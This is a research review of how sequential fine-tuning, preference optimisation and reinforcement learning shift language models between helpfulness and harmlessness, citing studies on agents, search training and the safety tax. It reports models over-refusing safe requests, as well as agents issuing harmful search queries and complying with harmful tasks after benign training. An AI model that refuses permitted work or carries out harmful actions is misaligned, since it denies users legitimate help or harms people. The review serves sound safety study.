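Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, scored how models act, which the probabilities of fixed answers don't show. The test was ToolEmu, 144 tasks in which a model works as an agent with software tools that another model simulates. Most of the requests are legitimate but easy to carry out dangerously. In one, a user asks for a larger dose of the diabetes drug metformin for a patient but doesn't say how much larger. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and changed the patient's record. After harmlessness training, it asked the user for the dose.

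An evaluator model scores each attempt from 0 to 3 on helpfulness and, separately, on harmlessness, which Plaut calls safety. The attempt that guessed the dose scored 3 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, and the one that asked for clarification scored 2 and 3. The original helpfulness instructions had largely asked whether the agent completed the task safely, so Plaut removed all mention of safety from them.

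To build the training data, Plaut ran 27 models on every task and paired attempts whose scores differed by at least 2 points. Plaut then trained four models using DPO with LoRA: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4 14B. Half of the tasks were used for training and half for testing, with three random splits. The evaluator that scored the final tests was never the one whose scores the model had trained on, which guards against models learning one evaluator's quirks.

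Plaut expected helpfulness training to erode the models' existing harmlessness. But all four scored poorly on harmlessness from the start, because they usually acted at the first opportunity without gathering information. Plaut therefore gave them harmlessness training first and measured how much of it survived:

harmlessness persistence = (harmlessness after both stages − harmlessness after helpfulness training alone) / (harmlessness after harmlessness training alone − harmlessness after helpfulness training alone)

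Suppose a model scores 1 for harmlessness after helpfulness training alone and 2 after harmlessness training alone. If it scores 1.8 after harmlessness training followed by helpfulness training, its harmlessness persistence is (1.8 − 1) / (2 − 1), or 0.8. A value of 1 means the second stage did not reduce harmlessness, and 0 means the model is no more harmless than one trained only for helpfulness. Helpfulness persistence uses the same formula with the two objectives swapped.

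Average harmlessness persistence was 0.84 at both penalty strengths, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.79 to 0.90 at β = 0.05 and 0.76 to 0.94 at β = 0.1. Average helpfulness persistence was 0.11 at β = 0.05 and 0.04 at β = 0.1, and neither was clearly different from zero. At β = 0.05, Phi 4 had the lowest harmlessness persistence (0.76) and the highest helpfulness persistence (0.40).

### One falling line

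Plaut also compared every trained model with its starting point. Gains in harmlessness went with losses in helpfulness along a single falling line, with an R² of 0.77, meaning that the line accounts for 77% of the variation. Training on both objectives at once only produced another point on this line. Averaged over the four models and both evaluators, the scores at β = 0.05 were:

| Training | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
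|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Harmlessness only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 2.13 | 1.58 |
| Both at once | 2.13 | 1.67 |

The last three rows are close together, so here too the order of training made little difference. The two persistence figures are therefore largely the same finding. If both orders led to exactly the same point, 84% of the way along a straight line from the helpfulness-only model to the harmlessness-only one, harmlessness persistence would be 0.84 and helpfulness persistence would have to be 0.16.

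A better combination was possible in principle, since GPT-5.1's attempts in the training data scored about 2.5 for helpfulness and 2.4 for harmlessness. Across all the attempts in the data, the two scores were almost unrelated (R² = 0.01). So the tasks don't require the trade-off, at least for a capable model.

One possible explanation is that the trained models mostly switched between acting at once and stopping to ask. Changing how often a model does each would move its average scores along a straight line. To move off that line, a model would have to do something else, such as look up the missing information and then act safely, and DPO may be poor at teaching behavior that a model rarely shows already. Plaut leaves the cause open. The joint training also used far fewer pairs, 2,093 or 3,580 depending on the evaluator, compared with more than 10,000 for each single objective. Plaut partly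 compensated by making three passes through the data, but more varied examples might have produced a better model.

### Why harmlessness might last longer

A stronger training signal for harmlessness explains the PKU-SafeRLHF results well. Many of the dataset's harmlessness pairs contrast a refusal with a clearly unsafe answer, and training on them produced a margin of 14, compared with 0.6 for helpfulness. On HH-RLHF, the two signals were closer in strength, and the absolute losses were also closer in size.

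Overlap between the objectives also helps. The preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF's helpfulness pairs are mostly benign, and training on them alone raised harmlessness accuracy to 73.5%, so a later helpfulness stage on such data adds to harmlessness. Plaut similarly suggests that, for agents, harmlessness training may produce a model already close to a local optimum for helpfulness, so the second stage changes little.

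But weak helpfulness training looks like the most likely explanation for Plaut's results. Helpfulness training alone left the average helpfulness score essentially unchanged (2.22 before, 2.21 after), so helpfulness persistence doesn't measure how much of a gain survived. Harmlessness training then lowered helpfulness by 0.73 points, and a helpfulness stage recovered only 0.14 of that, so the problem probably isn't just that the models had already learned most of what this data could teach them. Plaut doubts that the helpfulness training was simply ineffective but has not ruled it out. Until someone repeats the experiment with helpfulness training that demonstrably works, the 0.84 result is only weak evidence of how harmlessness would withstand a stronger second stage.

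Harmlessness may also be easier to learn. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Preference Optimization*, trained Llama 2 7B with DPO on helpfulness and then on harmlessness, using data to which they had added plain refusals. When tested after each of five passes through the harmlessness data, the model refused between 30.5% and 62.5% of 200 safe questions. This measures lost helpfulness more directly than either of the 2026 studies does. The 13B model ended up giving extremely simple, harmless answers every time.

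Lou and colleagues suggest that harmless answers follow simpler patterns than helpful ones. Harmlessness also dominated when they averaged the weights of a helpful model and a harmless one, which involves no training order. Their own method beat the averaged model on helpfulness in 79.0% of comparisons but on harmlessness in only 41.2%.

That method keeps the first objective in the second stage's reward. Its ideal result is

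π₂(y) ∝ π₁(y) × exp( [ α × R₁(y) + R₂(y) ] / β )

where R₁ is the helpfulness reward, R₂ is the harmlessness reward and α sets how much the second stage protects helpfulness. With α at 0.1, the model refused none of the 200 safe questions. The size of this effect is surprising. The first-stage model already contains R₁ at full weight, so in theory the new term raises the total weight on helpfulness by only a tenth. Plain DPO had probably strayed far from its ideal solution by overfitting to the refusals, and a small correction may have been enough to prevent that.

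All these models have 7 to 14 billion weights, and all the experiments used DPO with LoRA. Adapter size probably does not determine the results, since Plaut repeated the training with four times the adapter rank and found harmlessness persistence of 0.80 and 0.92. The choice of DPO may matter more, because reinforcement learning can strengthen behaviour that never appears in a fixed dataset.

### Cases where harmlessness fades

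Harmlessness is not always the more durable objective. Lou and colleagues also trained for harmlessness first and helpfulness second, using the original data without the added refusals. Their method's answers were more harmless than those of plain sequential DPO in about 76% of comparisons, but more helpful in only 53% to 56%. Plain helpfulness training had evidently removed a good deal of harmlessness that a small constraint could have preserved.

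In *OrthAlign*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a larger loss. They trained a Llama 3 model on harmlessness, then helpfulness, then truthfulness, and tested it with harmful requests. With plain DPO, the share of harmless answers rose only from 46.7% before the three stages to 52.7% after them. With their own method, which restricts each later stage to directions in the weights that the earlier training barely used, the share ended at 87.3%. This suggests that the harmlessness stage probably worked well and that the later stages undid most of the gain under plain DPO. A Mistral model showed the same pattern, ending at 27.1% with plain DPO and 78.0% with their method.

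These results count against the idea that later updates already avoid interfering with the earlier objective. If they did, forcing them to do so should have made little difference. The results also suggest that the starting model matters. Lin and colleagues started with models trained only by supervised fine-tuning, and the Mistral model gave harmless answers to 20.2% of the harmful requests. Bhandari and colleagues started with a finished assistant, whose earlier safety training may have made harmlessness easier to keep.

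Supervised fine-tuning can also reverse the asymmetry. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) paired capability tasks with safety tasks and fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B on each of the nine pairs in both orders. The capability tasks were multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions about science and common sense. The safety tasks were labelling toxic statements, avoiding social stereotypes when answering questions, and responding gracefully to criticism after saying something offensive.

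In all nine pairings, training on the second task reduced performance on the first more when the safety task came first. The average drop was 17.9 percentage points for the safety tasks and 3.8 for the capability tasks. Training on science questions after the stereotype task cut accuracy on the stereotype test by 43 points, while the reverse order cut accuracy on the science questions by only 1 point.

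Raw percentage points exaggerate this contrast. One capability test has yes-or-no answers, so guessing scores 50%, and the model reached only about 61% after training on it. Training on toxic statements then took away 9.3 points, most of its margin over guessing. The safety tasks are also mostly classification. Scores on the conversational task, which is closest to harmlessness in an assistant, fell by 0.8 to 4.4 points. So the study is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning can damage what a model has learned about toxicity and bias, but weaker evidence about whether the model will help with a harmful request.

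Ung and colleagues attribute the forgetting to the curvature of the loss. After training on the first task, the model sits near a minimum of that task's loss. The sharper the minimum, the more a small change in the weights raises the loss. The toxicity and stereotype tasks had markedly sharper minima than the capability tasks. Curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in average forgetting between tasks, although this figure rests on only six tasks.

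The damage was also uneven across groups, which an overall harmlessness score would not show. After training on toxic statements and then on a capability task, the model lost the most accuracy on statements about Muslims in all three pairings. In the worst case, one group's loss was 10 points greater than the average.

A third stage of training on a random 5% of the safety data, or roughly 110 examples for the toxicity and stereotype tasks, nearly restored the original performance with only a minor loss on the capability task. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that a model regains safety faster if its earlier safety training was longer. Training a fresh model on the same 5% would show how much of the recovery depended on what the model had kept from its earlier safety training.

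### Six objectives in a row

Developers may keep adding preferences long after the second stage. In *LifeAlign*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on six preference datasets in succession, with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO on each. With plain sequential training, a task's score fell by an average of 13.36 points between the end of its own training and the end of the whole sequence (a backward transfer of −13.36).

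That figure is an average of two word-overlap measures and a judge model's scores. The loss was 9.21 points on the judge model's scores alone. The last dataset, TruthfulQA, is about factual accuracy, and training on it may have changed the style of the answers more than their quality.

LifeAlign combines three measures against forgetting. First, it replays examples from earlier tasks in each new stage. Second, it multiplies the DPO loss for each pair by (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model currently gives to the correct ranking. A pair at 90% counts for 1% of its usual loss and a pair at 50% counts for 25%, so training concentrates on what the model has not yet learned. Third, before adding a stage's change to the weights, it discards the change's smallest components and halves the part that overlaps with earlier changes.

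Together, LifeAlign's new loss and weight adjustment brought average backward transfer to +0.91, compared with −4.46 for ordinary replay. Most of the improvement came from the weight adjustment. In one comparison using the judge's scores, replay alone gave −7.02, adding the new loss gave −4.47, and adding the weight adjustment instead gave −0.01. LifeAlign still performed well when Li and colleagues reversed the order of the six datasets.

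In the scores for individual tasks, helpfulness again fared worse than harmlessness. After plain sequential training, the judge gave the model 50.2 for harmlessness on the HH-RLHF data, compared with 45.8 for a model trained only on that task. For helpfulness it gave 34.6, compared with 55.1 for a model trained only on helpfulness. LifeAlign raised the sequential scores to 54.4 for harmlessness and 46.5 for helpfulness, so helpfulness was still well below what separate training achieved. However, the model was trained on another safety dataset after the helpfulness stage, which may have restored harmlessness and reduced helpfulness.

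## Training on ordinary tasks after alignment

Much of the training that follows alignment doesn't target harmlessness or its balance with helpfulness. Supervised fine-tuning on benign data has often made models comply with more harmful requests, though the size of the increase varies widely with the data, the settings and the test. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code seems to do less damage, but models that learn to use tools are a harder case.

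### The 2023 measurements

Most later work on the problem starts from Qi, Zeng and colleagues' *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned two finished assistants, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, for one pass (epoch) over three public datasets. Two of these, Alpaca and Dolly, contain ordinary requests with answers, and the third, LLaVA-Instruct, contains questions about images.

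The researchers then sent each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibits. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 against the usage policy. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5, so it excludes answers that helped only partly.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
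| Alpaca | 5.5%, 31.8% | 0.3%, 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5%, 23.9% | 0.6%, 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | 0%, 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset has its own standing instructions, which the researchers kept the same before and after training. They also found that people who deliberately fine-tune a model to remove its safeguards can do so far more completely than training on ordinary tasks does.

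The damage also depended on the training settings. The Llama figures come from Meta's recommended settings, which use batches of 128 examples per weight update. Larger updates and smaller batches, of 16 to 64 examples, generally did more damage. Extra epochs did not reliably increase the damage, perhaps because an overfitted model also gets worse at writing harmful answers. In both models, safety was consistently more fragile in some categories, such as malware and fraud, than in others.

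Qi and colleagues offered two explanations. The model may forget its earlier alignment, which would be a loss with no offsetting gain. Or training on helpful answers may conflict with harmlessness, in which case the model trades some harmlessness for helpfulness. The study did not measure over-refusal, so its results are consistent with both. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that over-refusal fell in Llama-3-8B as harmful compliance rose, which suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right.

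### Which examples do the damage

In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) looked for the benign training examples that most weaken safety in chat versions of Llama and Gemma. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), these examples tend to contain lists, bullet points or mathematical formatting. One possible reason is that many harmful answers are also lists of steps, so a model that learns to start a list immediately has less chance to refuse. Format can't be the whole explanation, because training on the same school mathematics problems made one of Springer and colleagues' two models much more harmful but barely changed the other.

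As a control, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions in Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with ones written by Llama-3.2-1B, then fine-tuned that same model on them. The model ended up far less harmful than after training on the original answers. With the Dolly questions, it was safer after one epoch than before fine-tuning, though slightly less safe by the end.

The mechanics of fine-tuning, such as the adapter and the compressed weights, therefore account for little of the damage. Most of it comes from training on answers that differ from what the model would have written. Huang, Chen and Dong's theory of supervised fine-tuning predicts this, since its driving and rebound forces cancel when the data match the model's current answers. So two datasets with equally harmless content can pose quite different risks to the same model, depending on how much their style differs from the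 model's own.

Removing visibly bad examples may not be enough either. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports experiments on synthetic records of models using tools. The researchers generated some of these records by prompting for harmful actions, then filtered the harmful actions out. Models trained on the filtered records still misbehaved as agents. The researchers suspect that the models learned this from subtler features of the records, such as the choice and order of tools, but did not establish which features were responsible.

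The same study distinguishes damage to general safety from damage to a model's behavior as an agent. All its fine-tuned models, including one trained on the ordinary tool-use dataset ToolACE, did worse by similar amounts on tests of hazardous knowledge, gender bias, toxicity and truthfulness, but no worse on general knowledge. However, they differed clearly in how they behaved as agents, which a general safety test would have missed.

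### How unstable the scores are

Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and Dolly, repeating each run with five random seeds and saving a copy of the model after each of five epochs. They tested the copies on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests in 44 categories. Fine-tuning raised compliance with these requests for every combination of model and dataset, but the size of the increase varied with the seed. After four epochs on Dolly, the Llama model's compliance ranged from 73% to 82% across seeds.

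Results also varied because language models usually choose among likely tokens partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Raising it from 0 to 0.7 increased average harmful compliance in the Llama models but had no clear effect on the Mistral ones. One fine-tuned Llama model was given the same request twice, to write abuse about Asian students. Its first response rebuked the user, and its second was xenophobic abuse.

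A gap of a few points between two single runs therefore means very little. A gap that size is too small to threaten the main finding of 2023, but it is large compared with many of the differences researchers report between training methods.

Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, and it became less harmful. They suspect that OpenAI had added its own safety measures, because the training log listed a safety evaluation. If so, outside researchers can no longer use the service to learn what fine-tuning alone does.

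A later study from the same institute found a less consistent effect, even in open models. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models and picked the saved copy of each that did best on the new task, as a practitioner probably would. After training on school mathematics, the share of answers that Llama Guard marked as harmful rose from 5.1% to 6.9% in Llama-3.1-8B but fell from 27.0% to 8.5% in Qwen3-4B. After training on science questions, the share in Llama-3.1-8B was 3.6%, below the original 5.1%.

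Harmfulness generally rose in the first epoch or two and then fell, and both 8-billion-parameter models ended near where they had started. Studies that stop after one epoch may therefore measure a model near its most harmful. But in the earlier experiments by Fraser and colleagues, harmful compliance stayed flat or kept rising, and neither group has an explanation for the difference.

The choice of test could even reverse the conclusion about whether training made a model more harmful. After mathematics training, Llama-3.1-8B was much less harmful than it had originally been on SORRY-Bench, but more harmful on requests from BeaverTails that GPT-4o had classified as having harmful intent.

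### Comparing training objectives

If unfamiliar answers cause the damage, a training objective that keeps the model close to its old answers should reduce it. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six objectives on four subjects, including school mathematics and legal reasoning. They trained LoRA adapters on 25,000 to 800,000 tokens. Their test put harmful requests inside five kinds of trick prompt, such as role-play, so it measured resistance to manipulation rather than the response to a plain request.

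The choice of training objective made little difference with up to 50,000 tokens. With several hundred thousand tokens of mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B became most vulnerable after supervised fine-tuning or DPO. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which adds a comparison between a preferred and a rejected answer to supervised fine-tuning, did best. Inoculation prompting also did well. It adds an explicit request for bad behaviour to half of the training prompts, so that the model learns to associate bad behaviour with such requests.

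At 800,000 tokens, the ORPO model complied with 8.7% of the trick prompts and solved 60.0% of the mathematics problems. With inoculation prompting, the figures were 9.3% and 73.5%. ORPO's compliance rate was only 0.6 points lower, but its accuracy was 13.5 points lower.

The training data also gave some objectives an advantage in this comparison. Vennemeyer and colleagues included unsafe answers among the rejected ones for DPO and ORPO, so those two methods received a form of safety training that ordinary supervised fine-tuning did not. This might explain ORPO's low vulnerability, but then DPO should have benefited too.

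The results for the KL penalty are harder to interpret. The paper describes the penalty as slowing the growth of vulnerability, but the KL-penalised mathematics models complied with 11.5% of the trick prompts on average across all budgets, the highest rate of the six. Supervised fine-tuning averaged 8.5%. On the legal and cybersecurity tasks, all six averages lay between 11.2% and 12.4%, and the differences were well within the margins of error.

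The KL penalty's strength was only 0.001, so it may have been too weak to affect refusals. It does seem to have had some effect, because the KL-penalised models showed no significant drift on questionnaires about narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy, while supervised fine-tuning, DPO and inoculation prompting all increased answers indicating these traits at the largest budgets.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

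There is a stronger case that RLVR is different, because the model learns from its own answers. It tries a problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, compared six models trained this way with two trained by supervised fine-tuning on written-out reasoning. They tested the models on 1,418 harmful or provocative prompts and compared each model's score with its own score before that training.

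On average, RLVR lowered the share of harmful answers by 3.2 percentage points, while supervised fine-tuning raised it by 24.8 points. But on the 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, by far the largest of the five test sets, harmful answers became more common in four of the six RLVR models. The average fell because of two mathematics models trained from the same starting model, which had a harmful-answer rate of 62.6% and so had plenty of room to improve. Three of the six RLVR runs, including these two, began from base models without ordinary alignment training, so they provide little evidence about whether alignment survives.

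The cleanest comparison is among four models that share the starting point Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct:

| Later training | Harmful answers to BeaverTails prompts | MATH500 accuracy | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 81.6% | 13.3% |
| RLVR | 15.7% | 82.2% | 16.7% |
| Supervised (OpenThinker) | 27.5% | 93.2% | 60.0% |
| Supervised (s1.1) | 50.3% | 91.6% | 53.3% |

RLVR did far less harm than supervised fine-tuning, but it also barely improved the model's results on the competition problems in MATH500 and AIME. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the gain there amounts to one more correct answer. The two supervised models both learned and changed a great deal. A fair test would compare RLVR with a supervised run at the same accuracy.

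Another RLVR model did learn a lot. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 64.6% to 78.2%, while the share of its answers to the BeaverTails prompts that were harmful rose only from 26.1% to 28.2%. This is encouraging, but this model was one of those that had started without alignment.

### The KL argument

Cho and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect RLVR to preserve safety. They treat the model as first choosing a path, meaning a general way of answering, and then writing the words. Each path r has a fixed chance g(r) of solving the task and a fixed chance s(r) of being safe. The optimum under a KL penalty then weights each path by w(r) = exp(g(r)/β), so

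change in average safety = Cov(s, w) / average of w

where the covariance and the average run over the reference model's paths. The covariance is positive if the paths that succeed tend to be the safer ones, negative if they tend to be less safe, and zero if success and safety are unrelated. In the last case, training leaves average safety exactly where it was.

Suppose the reference model takes an unsafe path 10% of the time. If safe and unsafe paths succeed equally often, the rate stays at 10%. If the unsafe path is 10 percentage points more likely to succeed and β is 0.1, its odds rise by a factor of e, and the model takes it 23% of the time.

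The KL penalty in the actual experiments was far weaker, with β set to 0.001 for the 32-billion-weight model. At that strength, if an unsafe path were just one percentage point more likely to succeed, full training would multiply its odds by about 22,000, and the model would take it almost every time. Nearly all the protection in this argument therefore comes from the assumption that success and safety are unrelated, not from the KL penalty. Cho and colleagues don't measure that relationship directly.

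They also derive a limit for cases where the assumption fails. The change in safety can't exceed the square root of the χ² divergence, another measure of the distance between the new model and the reference model. But if a path that the reference model took 10% of the time becomes certain, this limit is 3, which is uninformative because a probability can't change by more than 1.

The covariance formula makes a testable prediction. Training on mathematics should be fairly safe, because mathematics has little to do with whether an answer is dangerous. Training on a task that rewards habits resembling unsafe conduct should be less safe.

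### Models that learn to search

Search looks like an ordinary task. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama assistants with 3 to 32 billion parameters to answer factual questions using a search tool. They rewarded exactly correct answers in the right format. All the training questions were harmless.

When the researchers then sent harmful requests in the normal way, refusal scores were about the same before and after training, at about 92 out of 100 for Qwen and 97 for Llama. The Qwen models often turned a harmful request into a harmless search, for example by looking up the legal consequences of money laundering. The Llama model's searches were less safe, and it still issued harmful queries in 57.1% of cases with web search.

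The researchers then used a diagnostic condition in which the model must begin with a search before it can refuse. In this condition, the search-trained models repeatedly issued harmful queries. The safety scores of their queries were up to 68.6% lower than those of the original assistants for Qwen and up to 69.6% lower for Llama.

Yang and colleagues attribute this to the reward. A query that closely repeats the user's question tends to find the answer, so training reinforces repetition. This is good practice for harmless questions, but repeating a harmful question produces a harmful query. In the diagnostic condition, the models' queries did become much closer to the requests. Across copies saved over 200 training steps, accuracy also rose as the safety of the queries fell.

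This resembles the negative covariance in the formula, but the formula predicts no loss here, because repeating the question was safe on the training questions and so safety and success were unrelated. The damage arose because the model carried a habit from harmless questions over to harmful ones. Predicting it would require knowing how the rewarded habit affects the model's responses to requests outside the training.

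*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of having a search tool from the effect of training. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, and its last column shows accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. PPO, like GRPO, is a reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Version | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | Harmful answers, RRB | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
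| No search | 14.3% | 16.2% | 19.7% |
| Search, no further training | 27.3% | 29.1% | 28.1% |
| Search, trained with PPO | 36.3% | 32.4% | 38.3% |
| Search, trained with GRPO | 20.0% | 23.0% | 39.7% |
| Search, trained with PPO and safety rewards | 0.2% | 2.2% | 39.8% |

Much of the harm came from the tool and the instructions for using it, before any weights had changed. Training with PPO increased the harm, whereas GRPO reduced it while rewarding the same correct answers and reaching slightly higher accuracy.

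That is hard to explain by the reward alone. Zhan and colleagues used a stronger KL penalty with GRPO to keep training stable, which may have kept the model closer to its old behaviour, but staying close to it wouldn't make the model safer than the untrained agent. The GRPO model's safe answers were also less helpful, so it may just have become more inclined to refuse. Yang and colleagues found the reverse, that GRPO did more damage than PPO, but only in their diagnostic condition.

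For the last row, the researchers mixed about 12,000 harmful prompts into the training and rewarded safe queries as well as safe, helpful answers. Harmful answers almost disappeared, and accuracy did not fall. When the researchers left out the reward for helpfulness, the model was about as safe, but its safe answers became much less useful. On this task, then, a developer could make the model both safe and helpful by rewarding both. However, the accuracy tests contain no harmless questions that sound dangerous, so they would not reveal a rise in over-refusal.

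### Models that learn to act

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, also found that training agents weakens safety, but they used supervised training. They fine-tuned models on records of harmless web tasks and then measured how many harmless and harmful tasks the models completed.

| Model | Harmless tasks completed, before and after | Harmful tasks completed, before and after | Harmful tasks refused, before and after |
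|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2%, 22% | 24%, 62% | 32%, 8% |
| GLM-4-9B | 5%, 17% | 27%, 54% | 3%, 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3%, 7% | 14%, 57% | 3%, 13% |

Only Llama refused less often after training. Before training, Qwen neither refused nor completed the task in more than 80% of the harmful cases, probably because it tried and failed. At least part of its apparent loss of safety may therefore be a gain in competence. An agent that is not capable enough to cause harm passes a safety test, so any training that makes it more capable will look like misalignment.

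The results for programming are stronger evidence of a real loss. After training on code, Llama completed the same share of harmless tasks as before (72%), but the share of harmful tasks it completed rose from 43% to 66%, and its refusals fell from 15% to 3%. Refusals by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also fell, from 20% to 3%, although it had become more capable as well.

The relation between reward and unsafe behaviour can't explain these results, since supervised fine-tuning has no reward. It explains the harmful search queries fairly well but doesn't explain the difference between PPO and GRPO. More of the evidence fits a simpler reading, that supervised fine-tuning on unfamiliar answers can shift refusals a long way, while reinforcement learning, which works from the model's own attempts, mostly shifts plain refusals less, whether the task is mathematics or search. Harmful answers rose by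 6 points in the 32-billion-parameter mathematics model and by 3 to 9 points in the 7-billion-parameter search agent trained with PPO. The very large losses after search training appeared when the model had to act before it could refuse, which Cho and colleagues did not test.

### When safety training comes last

Developers can also train for reasoning first and safety afterwards. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this order in models with 32 billion weights. Their main example was s1.1, the supervised reasoning model that Cho and colleagues also tested. They fine-tuned it for five epochs on one of two sets of 1,000 safety examples. Examples in the first set have a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal. Those in the second, from the SafeChain dataset, have a long chain of reasoning before the answer.

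| Stage | Harmful answers | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% |
| After reasoning training | 60.4% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% |
| Then direct refusals | 0.8% | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.8% | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% |

GPQA consists of science questions that require doctoral-level knowledge. Training on direct refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the model then reasoned worse than it had before any reasoning training. Training on SafeChain weakened reasoning much less, but it also prevented far fewer harmful answers. The researchers call the loss of reasoning ability a safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) formally defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance from before safety training to after it, or zero if there is no drop. On the average of the three tests, the tax is 30.9 points for direct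 refusals and 7.1 for SafeChain.

Huang, Hu and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when the two stages follow each other, but their results support only a weaker claim. Training on a thousand examples that all contain brief reasoning followed by a refusal teaches a model to reason briefly, which is bad for mathematics whatever the subject of the examples. Neither safety dataset included any reasoning problems to preserve the model's skill. DeepSeek, whose R1 model inspired the experiment, designed its final stage to refine reasoning, helpfulness and harmlessness together.

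The measure of harm may also overstate the gain. The paper's example of a harmful question is a request for a Spanish swear word, which many people would want a model to fulfill. Some of the fall from 60.4% to 0.8% could therefore be new over-refusal, which the researchers did not test for.

The loss in reasoning performance depended on how well the training data suited the model. Training on SafeChain lowered the GPQA score of a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by only 1.0 point and reduced its harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. The researchers suggest that the loss was small because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples. A third model, LIMO, lost 8.1 points on GPQA and became no safer.

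Since then, researchers have tried to reduce the loss of reasoning ability from safety training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews some of their methods, including using safety examples written by an existing reasoning model, shortening the reasoning in those examples, and freezing the weights that matter most for reasoning. The finding that shorter reasoning helps seems at odds with the large loss caused by training on direct refusals. Perhaps shorter reasoning helps only as long as the model still reasons about the request. *SAVeR²* replaces most of the supervised training with reinforcement learning on safety prompts of moderate difficulty, after a short supervised warm-up.

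*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that the methods available by then reduced the loss but left a slight one. The remaining loss is equally consistent with a real conflict between the objectives and with safety data that still differ a little from the way the model would have reasoned. This kind of mismatch was also the main source of damage when Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on other people's answers.

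## Repeated fine-tuning and attempts to hold the balance

An organisation may fine-tune the same model several times as its needs change, and each round can shift the balance. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured harmful compliance and over-refusal after three rounds, with and without attempts to prevent the shift. Ordinary fine-tuning made the models more compliant with both harmful and harmless requests. Training on supplied refusals brought harmful compliance below its original level, but the models then refused far more harmless requests. Training the models to match their original outputs kept both rates close to their starting levels.

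### Three tasks in six orders

In their main experiments, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained the assistant versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to write code, summarise German texts and answer science questions, one task at a time, with 5,000 examples per task. After each task, they merged the LoRA adapter into the model and trained a new one for the next. They ran ordinary fine-tuning in all six possible task orders and used three of those orders for their main comparison of remedies.

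Over those three orders, Llama moved sharply towards compliance on both measures. Mistral started from a very different balance but moved in the same direction. Its harmful compliance rose from 52.1% to 69.6%, and its over-refusal on the hard OR-Bench prompts fell from 13.0% to 3.9%.

Harmful compliance ended above its starting level (5.8% for Llama) in all six task orders, but the size of the increase depended heavily on the last task. Each cell below gives the final rates for the two orders that end with that task.

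| Last task | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 43.3%, 52.1% | 76.2%, 74.6% |
| German summaries | 33.8%, 27.9% | 73.8%, 62.5% |
| Code | 19.6%, 24.6% | 57.9%, 67.1% |

Chance explains little of this. When the researchers repeated one order with three random seeds, the standard deviation was 2.5 points for Llama and 1.3 for Mistral.

The damage doesn't simply add up from task to task. Training on science questions raised Llama's harmful compliance rate to only 10.4% when they came first, but the rate averaged 47.7% when they came last. After code training, the rate was between 19.6% and 30.4% wherever code came in the sequence. In two orders, code training lowered the rate, once from 38.8% to 24.6%.

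In the two-stage DPO experiments, by contrast, reversing the order of the stages barely changed the final balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, as Wachi and colleagues' theorem predicts for stages with a KL penalty.

The order may also affect the trade-off itself. In the three orders of the main comparison, Llama's harmful compliance ended at 19.6%, 43.3% and 52.1%, but its over-refusal rates were within about four points of each other. If fine-tuning had only moved the model along a single trade-off curve, the versions that complied with many more harmful requests should also have refused clearly fewer harmless ones. The two versions that finished on science questions apparently complied with many more harmful requests with little or no reduction in over-refusal. Over-refusal was already low, at about 11%, so a small reduction could be hard to detect.

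### Two ways to replay

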